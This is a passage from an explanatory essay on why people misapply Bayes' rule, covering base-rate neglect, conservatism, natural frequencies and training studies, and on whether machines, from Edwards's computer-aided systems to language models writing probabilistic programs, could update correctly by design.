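Costello and Watts tested the idea by looking for combinations of judgments in which the shifts should cancel. By the rules of probability, the chance of A plus the chance of B equals the chance of both plus the chance of at least one. They used estimates from 83 people for twelve pairs of weather events, such as "cloudy" and "cold", on a random day in Ireland. The two sums differed by an average of only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale, even though people committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of the cases.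 If people judged each event by a separate rule of thumb, there would be no reason to expect the sums to be so close.

The results of Costello and Watts's second experiment fit the model less neatly. Two combinations in which noise should cancel averaged −3.9 and 3.8, and only together did they average almost exactly zero. A later version of the model, which allows extra noise in judgments about two events at once, can accommodate such deviations. Costello and Watts also estimated each person's noise from combinations in which it should not cancel. Noisier people committed the conjunction fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.57), a result that would be hard to get by chance.

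*The Bayesian Sampler*, by Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), offers a different explanation for the shift toward 50%. When people wonder whether they could knock a coconut off its stand at a fair, they remember or imagine a few throws. Someone who imagines one successful throw shouldn't conclude that success is certain. A sensible person combines the sample with a prior about what probabilities tend to be like. The simplest version treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand, which is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, so one success out of one becomes two out of three, or 67%.

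The bags of chips show how strong the effect could be. Suppose that someone's imagination produces the mostly red bag 97% of the time, which is the correct posterior in Edwards's problem. The average answer then depends on how many samples she draws:

| Samples drawn | Average answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 100 | 96% |

Three samples would be enough to reproduce the answers Edwards reported. (Zhu and colleagues tested judgments about the weather, so this is an illustration, not one of their results.) The adjustment makes the sampler's answers incoherent. After one imagined throw that hits the coconut and knocks it off, the sampler gives 67% to a hit, 67% to a hit that knocks it off and 33% to a hit that doesn't. The last two should add up to 67%, but they add up to 100%. Zhu and colleagues argue that this incoherence is worth accepting, because a person who draws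 new samples for every question will be incoherent anyway, and the adjustment makes individual answers more accurate.

The sampler and noisy-memory models predict the same average answers for single events, so those answers can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ on conditional questions, such as how likely frost is on an icy day. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about pairs of weather words that strongly go together. Under the noisy-memory model, eight combinations of their answers should average zero. Seven did not, and they deviated in the direction the sampler predicts. The sampler also gave the best account of average answers for 40 of the 59 people. The spread of individual answers supported the sampler less. In a second experiment, with 84 people, the noisy-memory model fitted more people than the sampler did once the comparison allowed samples of 24 or more.

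*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) later extended the approach to choices, confidence and response times. It uses samples in which each imagined case tends to resemble the one before.

Neither theory explains the best-known examples of base-rate neglect. A shift toward 50% can turn a correct answer of 97% into 78%, but it can't turn the cab problem's correct answer of 41% into 80%, or the mammogram problem's 7.8% into the 75% that doctors gave. However few samples a person draws, the average answer stays on the correct side of 50%. A person who started sampling from a biased place could do worse, but then the biased start would explain the error. Costello and Watts state that their original model doesn't cover Bayes' theorem.

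### Doubt about one's own answer

People often know that they are guessing. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) gave 500 people problems about two bags of coloured balls and asked after each answer how certain they were that the best possible answer was within one percentage point of theirs. Participants expressed some doubt about 93% of their answers, and the more doubt they expressed, the closer their answers were to 50%. As reported uncertainty rose from 0% to 50%, the weight they put on the base rate fell from 0.69 to 0.43, and the weight they put on the evidence fell from 0.37 to about 0.27.

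In the proposed mechanism, which resembles the sampler, a person has a rough idea of the right answer and a default answer. Enke and Graeber estimate that the default is very close to 50%. The less she trusts her rough idea, the closer she stays to the default. To test whether difficulty causes the errors, they made some problems harder without changing the correct answers, replacing figures such as 10% with sums such as (7 × 6 / 2 − 11)%. Reported uncertainty rose by 48% and answers moved closer to 50%, which is a problem for any theory that gives people a fixed α.

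Still, people who reported no doubt gave the base rate a weight of 0.69 and the evidence 0.37, when both should be 1. Either these people were unaware of their own noise or most of the conservatism has another cause. Enke and Graeber take no position on where the noise comes from or whether awareness of it changes people's answers.

A default of 50% also gives the wrong prediction for weak evidence. If a signal is right 55% of the time and the prior is even, a pull toward 50% would put answers below 55%, but people's answers are slightly above it. Augenblick and colleagues place the imprecision earlier in the calculation, in people's sense of how informative the signal is. Someone who can't tell exactly how strong a piece of evidence is will treat it as closer to moderate strength, which explains why people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

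### Limited computation, used well

Exact calculation takes any reasoner a lot of time and effort, so a procedure that makes mistakes may still be the best one available. In *Humans*, a talk about minds with limited resources, Griffiths describes a standard he calls resource rationality, under which a rational agent uses the procedure that best balances the quality of its actions against the computation needed to choose them.

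In Russian roulette, one of six chambers holds a bullet. Someone who decides whether to play by imagining five turns, with each outcome as likely as it really is, has a 40% chance of never imagining the bullet firing. It is safer to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much it matters. This makes death come to mind too often, but the resulting decisions vary much less from one small sample to the next. The same policy would lead a swimmer to overestimate the risk of a shark attack.

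The weakness of this approach is that it can explain almost any error as a way to save effort if the theorist is free to choose how much effort each kind of reasoning takes. One test is to pay people for accuracy, which should reduce their errors if they are saving effort. In the experiments Benjamin pooled, payment was associated with better weighting of the evidence but not of prior probabilities, which is at best half of what the theory predicts.

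Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Learning to Infer*, suggest that people don't work out each posterior from scratch but learn from experience a quick mapping from problems to answers, much as a small neural network would. Because its capacity is limited, the mapping is most accurate for the problems that come up most often. People who have mostly met informative priors and weak evidence learn to rely on the prior, while people with the opposite experience learn to rely on the evidence. Either habit causes errors on unfamiliar problems, so the same mechanism can produce both conservatism and base-rate neglect. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this by giving groups of people different mixtures of practice problems, which changed whether they underweighted the prior or the evidence. Errors outside the laboratory are harder to explain this way because doing so requires knowing which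 problems people have met before.

### Where people come close to Bayes' rule

Any explanation also has to allow for tasks that people do well. In *Bayesian Integration in Sensorimotor Learning*, Körding and Wolpert (2004) had people reach for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the finger but was shifted sideways by a random amount that averaged 1 cm. People learned this distribution over about a thousand movements. Halfway through each reach, they briefly saw the cursor, sometimes sharp and sometimes blurred. If the glimpse suggests a shift of 2 cm, a Bayesian corrects by almost 2 cm when the cursor is sharp and by an amount closer to the average of 1 cm when it is blurred, and people did the same. They saw where their finger had ended up only on trials with a sharp glimpse, so they could not have learned the corrections for blurred ones by trial and error.

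Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, found something similar for everyday knowledge. They asked people to predict, for instance, a film's total earnings from its takings so far, or a man's lifespan from his current age. The best way to predict depends on the prior. Lifespans cluster around a typical value, so the prediction should hardly change until the man is old. Film earnings vary enormously, so the prediction should be a multiple of the takings so far. The median answers followed both patterns and were mostly close to the Bayesian ones. People overestimated how long pharaohs reigned, apparently because they had the wrong prior.

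Median answers can hide how little each person knows, though. In a reanalysis, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed that the group's answers would look much the same if each person knew only two examples of each kind of event. This account also fitted the variation between people better than one in which everyone had accurate priors.

These successes are compatible with the failures on the cab and chip problems. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from how it computes it. A Bayesian model of reaching describes how the correction depends on the glimpse and past experience. It doesn't imply that anything in the brain multiplies probabilities. A procedure that uses a few samples or a learned mapping could produce nearly the same corrections and still fail on other tasks. In the reaching task, people learn the prior through practice and respond by moving. In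 the cab problem, they read two percentages in a paragraph and have to work out how to combine them, which skill at reaching does little to help with.

Supporters of a Bayesian theory can use this distinction to defend it too easily, by crediting every success to the computation and blaming every failure on the procedure. Researchers can also adjust the priors and likelihoods afterwards to fit almost any result, according to critics cited by Costello and Watts. That objection is weaker against Körding and Wolpert, who set the prior themselves, and against Griffiths and Tenenbaum, who took theirs from real data. The most convincing evidence for the procedures comes from errors that researchers predicted in advance, as Zhu and colleagues did for conditional questions and Dasgupta and colleagues did for the effects of practice.

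### Hardware, method or understanding?

Costello and Watts attribute the errors to hardware, since memory itself is unreliable. Averaging many answers from the same person would not fix this, because the average is also too close to 50%. In the Bayesian sampler, hardware limits the number of samples, but the adjustment toward 50% is a method, and a good one for small samples. More time to think should therefore improve the answers. Resource rationality and learning to infer also attribute the errors to method, so the errors should change with the stakes or with experience, respectively. The discount on priors could come from either hardware or method, and Enke and Graeber deliberately combine all sources of doubt in their measure.

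According to representativeness and Bar-Hillel's account of relevance, people make these errors because of how they understand the problem. Someone who judges by resemblance, or who thinks the proportion of cabs is irrelevant, could answer 80% even with perfect memory and arithmetic.

The evidence suggests that more than one of these limits is real. Conservatism with chips grows as the problem gets harder, which fits noise or a rough method. In the cab problem, the answers that are far off go past 50%, and the errors shrink when the wording makes the base rate look relevant, which suggests a failure of understanding. Separate causes would also explain why the two errors are nearly unrelated across individuals. A machine with reliable memory and arithmetic would avoid the errors that come from noise, but it would still have to work out which number in the problem's text is the prior.

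## Do better formats, training or expertise correct the errors?

Some people can't tell which number in a problem is the prior, and one way to help them is to write the problem so that they don't need to. In the mammogram problem, the counts of women who test positive, 8 with cancer and 95 without, already reflect the 1% base rate. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies and have studied them more closely than any other remedy.

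### Counting instead of multiplying

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explain the advantage by imagining an old doctor in a society without writing, who has seen a disease and its symptom in these same numbers. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs to remember only the 8 people who had both and the 95 who had the symptom alone. She doesn't need to remember how rare the disease is, because she would have seen fewer than 8 such cases if it were rarer. A medical student given the same information as percentages must subtract the base rate from 1, multiply twice, add and divide.

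Rescaled counts lose this advantage. For example, "80 out of 100 women with cancer" and "96 out of 1,000 healthy women" don't show how many women have cancer, so the reader needs the base rate again. Percentages of a population have the same drawback. In one of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's studies, students used a correct method in 11% of answers when the numbers were percentages of people and in 12% when they were probabilities for a single person.

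In their main experiment, 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule, each worked through 15 problems in two versions and wrote down their reasoning. An answer counted as Bayesian only if both the number and the written method were right. Some versions gave the usual three figures (the base rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate), while others gave only the two needed for the final division.

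| Figures in the problem | Bayesian answers with probabilities | Bayesian answers with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| The usual three | 16% | 46% |
| Only the two needed | 28% | 50% |

A shorter calculation therefore helped even without counts, though counts helped more. Some students who answered incorrectly reported the detection rate, and others subtracted the false-positive rate from it. In the mammogram problem, these methods give 80% and 70.4%, both within the range of estimates from Eddy's doctors.

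Later studies have found lower success rates. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, analysed 90 comparisons from 30 papers and confirmed that natural frequencies help. Their full meta-analysis, published in 2017, found that an average of 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, according to Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. The Salzburg students may have done better because they were paid, had unlimited time and were not marked down for errors in the final division. Scoring can also inflate the benefit. Pighin (2016) argued that one study had found an advantage for natural frequencies only because it accepted wrong answers such as "12 out of 10,000", which divides the number of true positives by the whole population.

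So three quarters of people still fail when the problem requires only choosing the right two numbers and adding once. Weber and colleagues found one reason by giving 180 students, most of them future mathematics teachers, a problem in each format and asking them to write out their calculations. In 49% of the problems that stated counts, the students converted the counts into probabilities. Only 9% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 61% when students kept the counts. The few who converted probabilities into counts got 53% right. The students chose their own method, so the difference could arise because stronger students preferred counts, although those on the most mathematical course, who answered far more problems correctly than the rest, were no more likely to use them. Weber and colleagues blame schooling, since German textbooks teach probability calculations and mostly ignore natural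 frequencies.

Even simple arithmetic deters some people. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes an experiment in which success dropped sharply once a problem needed more than one operation, although each was elementary. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) found that, among 342 college students, natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. But Brase and Hill report that a later study using the same problems didn't reproduce this result. In that study, more numerate people did better with or without natural frequencies, and natural frequencies helped people at every level of numeracy.

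### Why do counts help?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggested that minds evolved to learn from cases met one at a time, as foraging animals do. Percentages became common only in the nineteenth century, so people may fail with them as a pocket calculator would fail with Roman numerals. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further and proposed that people have evolved reasoning mechanisms that take frequencies as their input. Barbey and Sloman (2007), in *Base-rate respect*, argued instead that counts help only because they make it easy to see that the 8 women with cancer who test positive are among the 10 with cancer, who are among the 1,000 screened. Anything else that makes these nested sets clear should help too.

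The explanations are hard to separate because natural frequencies always come as nested sets. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez tried to keep the sets and remove the counts by describing a single patient who has, say, 4 chances out of 10 of showing a symptom. People solved these problems fairly well. Brase and Hill reply that "4 chances out of 10" is still a count. In an experiment by Brase, people read identical "chances" problems and then described how they had understood them. Those who had thought of frequencies did better than those who had thought of probabilities. Brase and Hill consider this strong evidence for their view, but people chose their own interpretation, and those who are good at such problems may be more likely to think of frequencies.

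Brase also compared pictures and found that arrays of small icons, which people can count, helped much more than overlapping circles, with circles containing dots in between. This is a problem for the nested-sets account, because circles show which group lies inside which. However, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) describes experiments by Miroslav Sirota and others in which making icons more realistic did not help, and pictures helped only when they clarified relations between sets that the text had obscured. More realistic icons are no easier to count, though, so the result about realism does little to undermine Brase's.

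Sirota's training experiment is a better test. All the students learned with diagrams, but some had problems worded as chances and others had problems worded as frequencies. Between 64% and 74% gave correct answers afterwards and about 55% did a week later. The data were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. In another study that Fenwick and colleagues review, advanced medical students read diagrams that laid out every branch of a diagnostic problem. With one type of diagram, they solved 73% of problems when the numbers were given as probabilities and 80% when they were given as natural frequencies, a far smaller gap than in ordinary text problems. The diagrams already showed the results of the arithmetic, so the students only had to find the right numbers.

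In *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer found that differences in analytic ability predicted who succeeded on problems stated as counts. Analytic ability should matter little if evolution had made the processing of counts automatic. Brase and Hill object that a specialised mechanism can still depend on general resources, just as every program on a laptop stops when the battery runs out. Their reply is fair, but it makes their account harder to test.

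Brase and Hill conclude that the evidence favours an evolved sensitivity to frequencies. The training and diagram results suggest instead that most of the improvement comes from making the problem's structure visible, perhaps with a smaller extra benefit from counting. None of these experiments tests the claim about evolution directly, since people who have counted things since early childhood would find counts easy even without an evolved sensitivity to them.

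### Does training last?

In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer compared lessons on inserting probabilities into Bayes' rule with lessons on turning probabilities into natural frequencies using a grid or a tree. According to Fenwick and colleagues' summary of the results, almost nobody could solve the problems beforehand. Afterwards, about 60% of answers were correct with the rule and 75% to 90% with natural frequencies, and both groups could handle new problems. Five weeks later, accuracy in the rule group had fallen to about 20%, while the frequency group had kept most of its gains.

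However, people who had learned the formula stayed at about 70% when they expected a reward for remembering it, though some had practised in the meantime. People can evidently learn the formula, but most forget it if they have no reason to use it. Two months after a one-hour class for medical students, 47% of those taught natural frequencies answered correctly, compared with 16% of those taught the formula. In a study of South Korean medical students, accuracy was high after either kind of lesson, and students who already knew the formula often did at least as well with it as with natural frequencies.

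Practising doctors can also learn to convert probabilities into natural frequencies. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists correctly interpreted a positive mammogram from probabilities, and that 87% did so after learning the conversion. These results come from tests that asked people to use a method they had been taught, so they don't measure how often a doctor remembers to use it during an appointment.

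The method also becomes unwieldy with a lot of evidence. A tree for one disease and ten yes-or-no symptoms ends in 2,048 counts, and one for twenty symptoms ends in more than two million. Nobody can draw a tree that large, and most of its branches would contain no patients.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

People rarely take lessons in probability outside a laboratory, but they do see how things turn out. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) tested whether seeing outcomes is enough to correct base-rate neglect. In their problem, which had the same numbers as the cab problem, 15 of 100 projects are successes, and a test identifies successes and failures correctly 80% of the time. In each of 200 rounds, the computer drew a project at random and tested it. Participants stated how likely a success was after a positive result and after a negative one, and then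 saw what had happened. A list of all earlier outcomes stayed on the screen.

Half of the 128 students knew the 15% base rate and the 80% accuracy, so they could have calculated the correct answer of 41% for a positive result in the first round. But 56% of this group ignored the base rate completely, answering 80% for a positive result and 20% for a negative one. The other half knew neither number and had to learn from the outcomes alone.

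| Information | Average answer after a positive result, round 200 |
|---|---|
| Both numbers | 54% |
| Neither number | 46% |
| Both numbers, plus a message after round one to anyone whose answers were wrong | 43% |
| Both numbers, plus a running summary of outcomes | 44% |
| Neither number, plus a running summary | 41% |

Feedback reduced the first group's error, since its average answer had started at 64%. But the group still finished further from 41% than people who had never seen the numbers, even though it had all the information needed for an exact answer. The difference came from the students who had ignored the base rate in the first round. The rest of the group ended up with much the same answers as the people who hadn't seen the numbers.

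Esponda and colleagues attribute this to a wrong mental model, a mistaken understanding of the problem that makes people confident in their answer. People who received the message learned well even though it told them only that their answers were wrong, which supports this explanation. Confidence also made people less curious about feedback. When other participants could lock in their answers at any point and stop seeing feedback, half of those who knew the numbers did so within 20 rounds, compared with 6% of those who didn't. A fitted learning model suggests that giving feedback too little weight and paying too little attention to it both mattered.

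The researchers then changed the base rate to 95% and the accuracy to 85%, and gave both original groups the new numbers. By then almost everyone had seen summaries of the outcomes and settled close to the correct answers for the old problem. Complete base-rate neglect was less common among people who had worked with the old numbers (25%, against 47% in the other group), so some of them had learned that base rates matter. But that group's average answer after a negative result was 41%, when the correct answer was 77%. Most had apparently learned the right answer to one problem without learning how to work it out. *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023) tested an even simpler lesson, that a positive signal should raise a probability and a negative one should lower it. Only half of the people who had learned this from feedback still followed it when the numbers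 changed.

Overconfidence had a similar effect in a voting game, where one option looked like a gamble but never paid less than the safe one. After 99 rounds, 57% of people who knew the payoffs chose the apparent gamble, compared with 75% of people who had started without knowing them. When the researchers described the options more confusingly, people who knew the payoffs were less confident, and 70% ended up choosing correctly.

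Whether people use base rates properly also depends on what they get feedback about. *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning* describes a 1982 experiment by Christensen-Szalanski and Beach. People used the base rate properly after seeing cases that showed both the test result and the true condition. They did not when they had seen only how common the condition was and had read how accurate the test was. A doctor who knows a test's published accuracy but rarely finds out what became of the patients is in a similar position.

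### Doctors and courts

In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (1978), Casscells, Schoenberger and Grayboys asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false-positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, if nothing else is known about that person. The answer is about 2% if the test catches every case. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95%. In *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014), Manrai and colleagues put almost the same question to 61 doctors and students in Boston. Fourteen got it right, and the most common answer was again 95%.

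The wording may explain some of these mistakes. Someone who took "a false-positive rate of 5%" to mean that 5% of positive results are wrong would be right to answer 95%. When Cosmides and Tooby restated the problem more clearly and in counts, most of their participants solved it. Those participants were paid Stanford students, however, and Brase and Hill note that unpaid students at Brown did worse on the same task. Medical training doesn't guarantee that counts will help. Brase and Hill describe a study of screening for a birth defect in which counts (natural frequencies) helped obstetricians but not midwives, pregnant women or their partners.

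In practice, doctors usually aren't told the base rate, so their own estimates of it matter too. Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 American practitioners to estimate the chance of disease in four common situations. The practitioners overestimated it in all four, both before the test and after a positive result. After a positive mammogram, for instance, their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer was 50%, while the published evidence supported 3% to 9%.

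Updating was only part of the problem. For a urine culture, the typical practitioner raised the odds of infection about ninefold, as the evidence supports. The final estimate was still 80%, when the correct figure was below 10%, because the starting estimate was far too high. For a cardiac stress test, practitioners raised the odds about 21-fold when the evidence justified less than threefold. Correcting the starting estimate in the first case and the assumed strength of the test in the second requires facts about patients and tests, which a lesson in Bayes' rule wouldn't provide.

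The prosecutor's fallacy is confusing the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. Suppose a DNA profile occurs in one person in 100,000 and any of a million people could have committed a crime. About ten innocent people will match, as well as the culprit. If nothing else points to the defendant, the probability of guilt is about 1 in 11, but a jury may take "one in 100,000" to be the chance that the defendant is innocent. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* cites studies in which natural frequencies helped judges, lawyers and law students understand what a DNA match means.

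Weber and colleagues mention the case of Sally Clark, an English solicitor convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring 1 in 8,543, the estimated chance of one such death, which ignored the possibility that a family's genes or home could make a second death more likely after the first. Even a correct figure would not have been the probability that she was innocent. Two murders in one family are also extremely rare, and the jury needed to compare the two explanations. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that double cot deaths are several times as common as double infant murders, which would make murder the less likely explanation based on the deaths alone. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist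 had failed to disclose medical test results.

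## What is the argument that a machine could have correct updating built in?

Most people who learn Bayes' rule as a formula forget it within weeks, while a computer can store it indefinitely. Since the 1960s, researchers have therefore proposed that machines do the calculation. Some wanted a machine to combine evidence that people had already judged. Others imagined a machine that would do all the reasoning itself, and do it correctly because its designers had built it to.

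### Jaynes's robot

The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave the purest version of the idea. Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, asks the reader to help design the brain of an imaginary robot. The robot gives every statement it considers a degree of plausibility, which it revises whenever new evidence arrives. Jaynes preferred this question to asking how human brains work, which he thought nobody could yet answer. He set the robot five requirements:

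1. It represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers.
2. Its plausibilities move in the direction that common sense expects.
3. If it can reach a conclusion in more than one way, every way gives the same answer.
4. It takes into account all the relevant evidence it has.
5. If it knows the same things in two problems, it assigns the same plausibilities in both.

According to Jaynes, only the rules of probability meet these requirements, a claim he also defends in *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?* The third requirement leads to Bayes' rule. To judge how plausible it is that a woman has cancer and tests positive, the robot can start from the cancer or from the test, and the two routes must agree:

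P(H) × P(E|H) = P(E) × P(H|E)

Dividing both sides by P(E) gives the rule. The proof that no other system works goes back to the physicist Richard Cox in 1946 and requires some technical assumptions. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern later found a counterexample for cases with a finite number of statements. But the betting and accuracy arguments lead to the same rule from different starting points, so the case for it doesn't depend on Cox's proof.

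Jaynes thought computers would be safer than people for some tasks because they don't get bored, get confused by emotion or secretly pursue aims of their own. He meant programs whose rules people choose and write down. But he admitted that very few programs then in use met all his requirements, and that most relied on intuitive shortcuts. His robot can also reason only about unambiguous statements that are either true or false, so someone has to translate the problem into that form first.

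### People judge, the computer multiplies

Edwards's experiments with poker chips had convinced him that people judge single pieces of evidence fairly well but combine them badly, so he built a working system that split these tasks between people and a computer. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) describes a design in which people estimate the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence and a computer combines the estimates by Bayes' rule. Once the likelihoods are available, only arithmetic remains, which Edwards wrote "should never be done by men when there is a machine handy".

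*Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) reports the main trial. In it, 34 students spent about ten hours learning the history and politics of an imaginary 1975, then worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 items of news from radar stations, spies and satellites. One item reported that the output of Soviet parachute factories and boot shops implied a 20% increase in paratroop units. The students had to compare peace with each of five possibilities for war, starting from odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace.

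The experimenters first planned to ask for likelihoods, but couldn't do the task themselves when they tried it. One problem was irrelevant detail. A report that a cake at a diplomatic reception had a flag surrounded by candied flowers is more probable, under any hypothesis, than a report that specifies candied edelweiss. The extra detail lowers every likelihood but doesn't change their ratios, so the experimenters asked for ratios instead.

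One group of students estimated these ratios, and the computer did the rest. The other groups combined the evidence themselves and gave their conclusions as odds, as probabilities or as fair prices for insurance against each war. All the groups largely agreed about which way the evidence pointed, but the computer reached much stronger conclusions. Edwards fitted lines to the final answers to compare them:

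| Computer, from people's likelihood ratios | People stating odds | People stating probabilities | People pricing insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 for war | 4.0 to 1 | 4.6 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 19 to 1 for war | 2.0 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

Edwards had designed the insurance task to resemble the way commanders already worked, and he considered the computer-assisted system far more efficient. However, imaginary wars have no correct probabilities, so the trial couldn't show whether 99 to 1 was right or whether the students had exaggerated their ratios and the computer had multiplied the exaggerations. Edwards had also chosen mostly unrelated items, which suits a system that multiplies ratios.

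Phillips ran a smaller experiment that did have correct answers. Six editors of a student newspaper judged whether pairs of letters such as "th" came more often at the beginning or the end of words in their editorials, and by what factor. A computer had counted the real frequencies. The editors then saw samples of ten pairs, drawn either from the beginnings of words or from the ends, and stated the odds that each sample came from the beginnings rather than the ends. Applying Bayes' rule to the editors' ratios gave much better odds than the editors gave directly. The calculated odds were roughly as strong as they should have been, sometimes a little too strong and sometimes too weak.

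Not every trial favoured the computer. In a 1963 study by Kaplan, Lichtenstein and Newman, people watched where bombs fell and inferred the intended target. Combining their likelihoods by computer did slightly worse than asking them for the final probabilities. Edwards attributed this to participants replacing the experimenters' complicated model with a simpler one.

A follow-up to the war trial showed how human errors can get back into such a system. Eleven of the students, eight of them retrained from the other groups, estimated likelihood ratios for nine scenarios. Some of the students could see the computer's current conclusion on the screen. Where the estimates of the group without this display changed the odds by a factor of 100, those of the group with it changed them by a factor of only about 20. The computer multiplied correctly for both groups, but the students who could see its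 conclusion had apparently adjusted their ratios to get the result they wanted.

### The argument and its premises

Later writers on artificial intelligence removed the people from the system. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, argues that an artificial mind "might never have the biases in the first place". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar claim the same year in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, where improved rationality is one of several advantages they expect machines to have. They point out that AI researchers already design agents around Bayesian probability and the maximization of expected value. Both papers discuss rationality in general and pay little attention to experiments on updating. Applied to Bayes' rule, the argument runs:

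1. The correct rule for updating is known, and applying it is mechanical.
2. People's errors in applying it come from features of human minds.
3. A designed system need not have those features.
4. Therefore, a designed system could update correctly by construction.

The rule is mechanical only once someone has supplied a prior, the likelihoods and the ways in which pieces of evidence depend on one another. The mammogram problem prints the numbers on the page, but nobody has counted how often boot production rises before a war. Dependence is especially easy to get wrong. In *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing* (1971), Edwards describes a chain of military analysts. The first thinks a blob on a photograph is a tank, the next reports that tanks are moving along a road, and a third infers that an attack is coming. He expected such chains to be overconfident at the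 top because they neglect dependence. A related danger is that each analyst treats the previous guess as a fact. If there are three steps, each 80% likely to be right given that the earlier ones are, the whole chain has only a 51% chance of being right. A computer that receives just the last analyst's 80% can't recover the lost doubt. (Nor does "mechanical" mean fast, since the exact calculation can be far too long to finish.)

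The claim about human minds is true of some errors. A computer doesn't misremember which days were rainy or lose interest after the fortieth bead. But Sotala himself attributes some biases to limited computation, citing evidence that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias. That correlation is weak evidence about the cause, and it doesn't concern Bayes' rule. If Sotala is right, though, any machine whose problems are large relative to its computing power could make the same errors. A program that worked like the Bayesian sampler, with only a few samples per question, would be conservative too. A machine can also misunderstand a problem as people do, for example by mistaking another number in a paragraph for the prior.

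A designed system need not share human weaknesses, since even a spreadsheet can solve the cab problem. It is harder to tell whether a system that learned its behaviour shares them. Developers choose a neural network's structure, data and training method, but they don't write the rules it ends up following. A network that learns from human writing could pick up human mistakes. Sotala's argument relies on artificial minds being easy to understand and modify, and he concedes that the advantages shrink if they aren't.

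The conclusion therefore holds for a system that receives a complete problem in a suitable form and has enough time to solve it. Such a system updates correctly from the numbers it has, but this is only one of the standards for good probabilities. It will still give a wrong answer if it starts from a wrong base rate, like the doctor who overestimates how common breast cancer is.

### What "built in" can mean

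An inference engine is a program that computes posterior probabilities from a human-written model. In a probabilistic programming language, for instance, a programmer describes how the data could have arisen: pick a woman, give her cancer with probability 1%, then make her test positive with probability 80% if she has cancer and 9.6% if she doesn't. Given a positive test, the engine calculates a 7.8% probability that she has cancer. If its code is correct and it uses an exact method, its answer is guaranteed to follow from the model and the evidence, though the model isn't guaranteed to be accurate. The answer also won't depend on the order in which the evidence arrives, unless the model makes the order matter.

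Developers can instead train a neural network to output posteriors directly, by giving it many simulated problems and penalizing inaccurate answers. With a suitable penalty, the correct posterior gets the best average score. Training therefore pushes the network to approximate Bayes' rule on problems like those it was trained on, but it doesn't guarantee that any single answer is accurate.

A general system, such as a language model that can run code, may use a separate inference engine rather than be one itself. The engine's guarantee then covers only the calculation. The general system still has to recognise that a problem calls for the engine, translate the problem correctly and use the result. Suppose it enters a prior of 50% instead of 1% in the mammogram problem. The engine will correctly calculate 89% from that input, but the answer will still neglect the base rate. In Edwards's system,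 people filled this role by supplying the inputs, and the computer could not check them.

The guarantee of correct updating tends to weaken as a system handles a wider range of problems. An engine with a fixed model of breast screening can't make predictions about a canoe race. A general system can handle both, but more of its answer depends on steps that Bayes' rule doesn't govern.

### Language models that write the model

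Joshua Tenenbaum, who worked with Griffiths on everyday predictions, wants a system that has this range but still uses an inference engine. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) proposes that language models should translate ordinary language into small probabilistic programs and leave the updating to the engine. The language model would supply the likelihoods, as people did in Edwards's system, and would also write the hypotheses and priors.

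One prototype reasons about team sports. It might read that Val and Gale lost a canoe race to Sam and Kay, and that Val and Harper then beat Sam and Ness, and then be asked how strong Sam is. The language model first turns the results and the question into code. It then suggests in plain English what might matter, for example that athletes differ in strength and that stronger ones tend to try harder. Finally, it turns these suggestions into a program, which the engine uses to calculate the answer. Tenenbaum and his colleagues also tested facts that nobody had planned for, such as a player competing with a stomach virus. The system has to add the illness to its model, because beating a sick opponent is weaker evidence of strength. Keeping each model small should also keep the calculation manageable.

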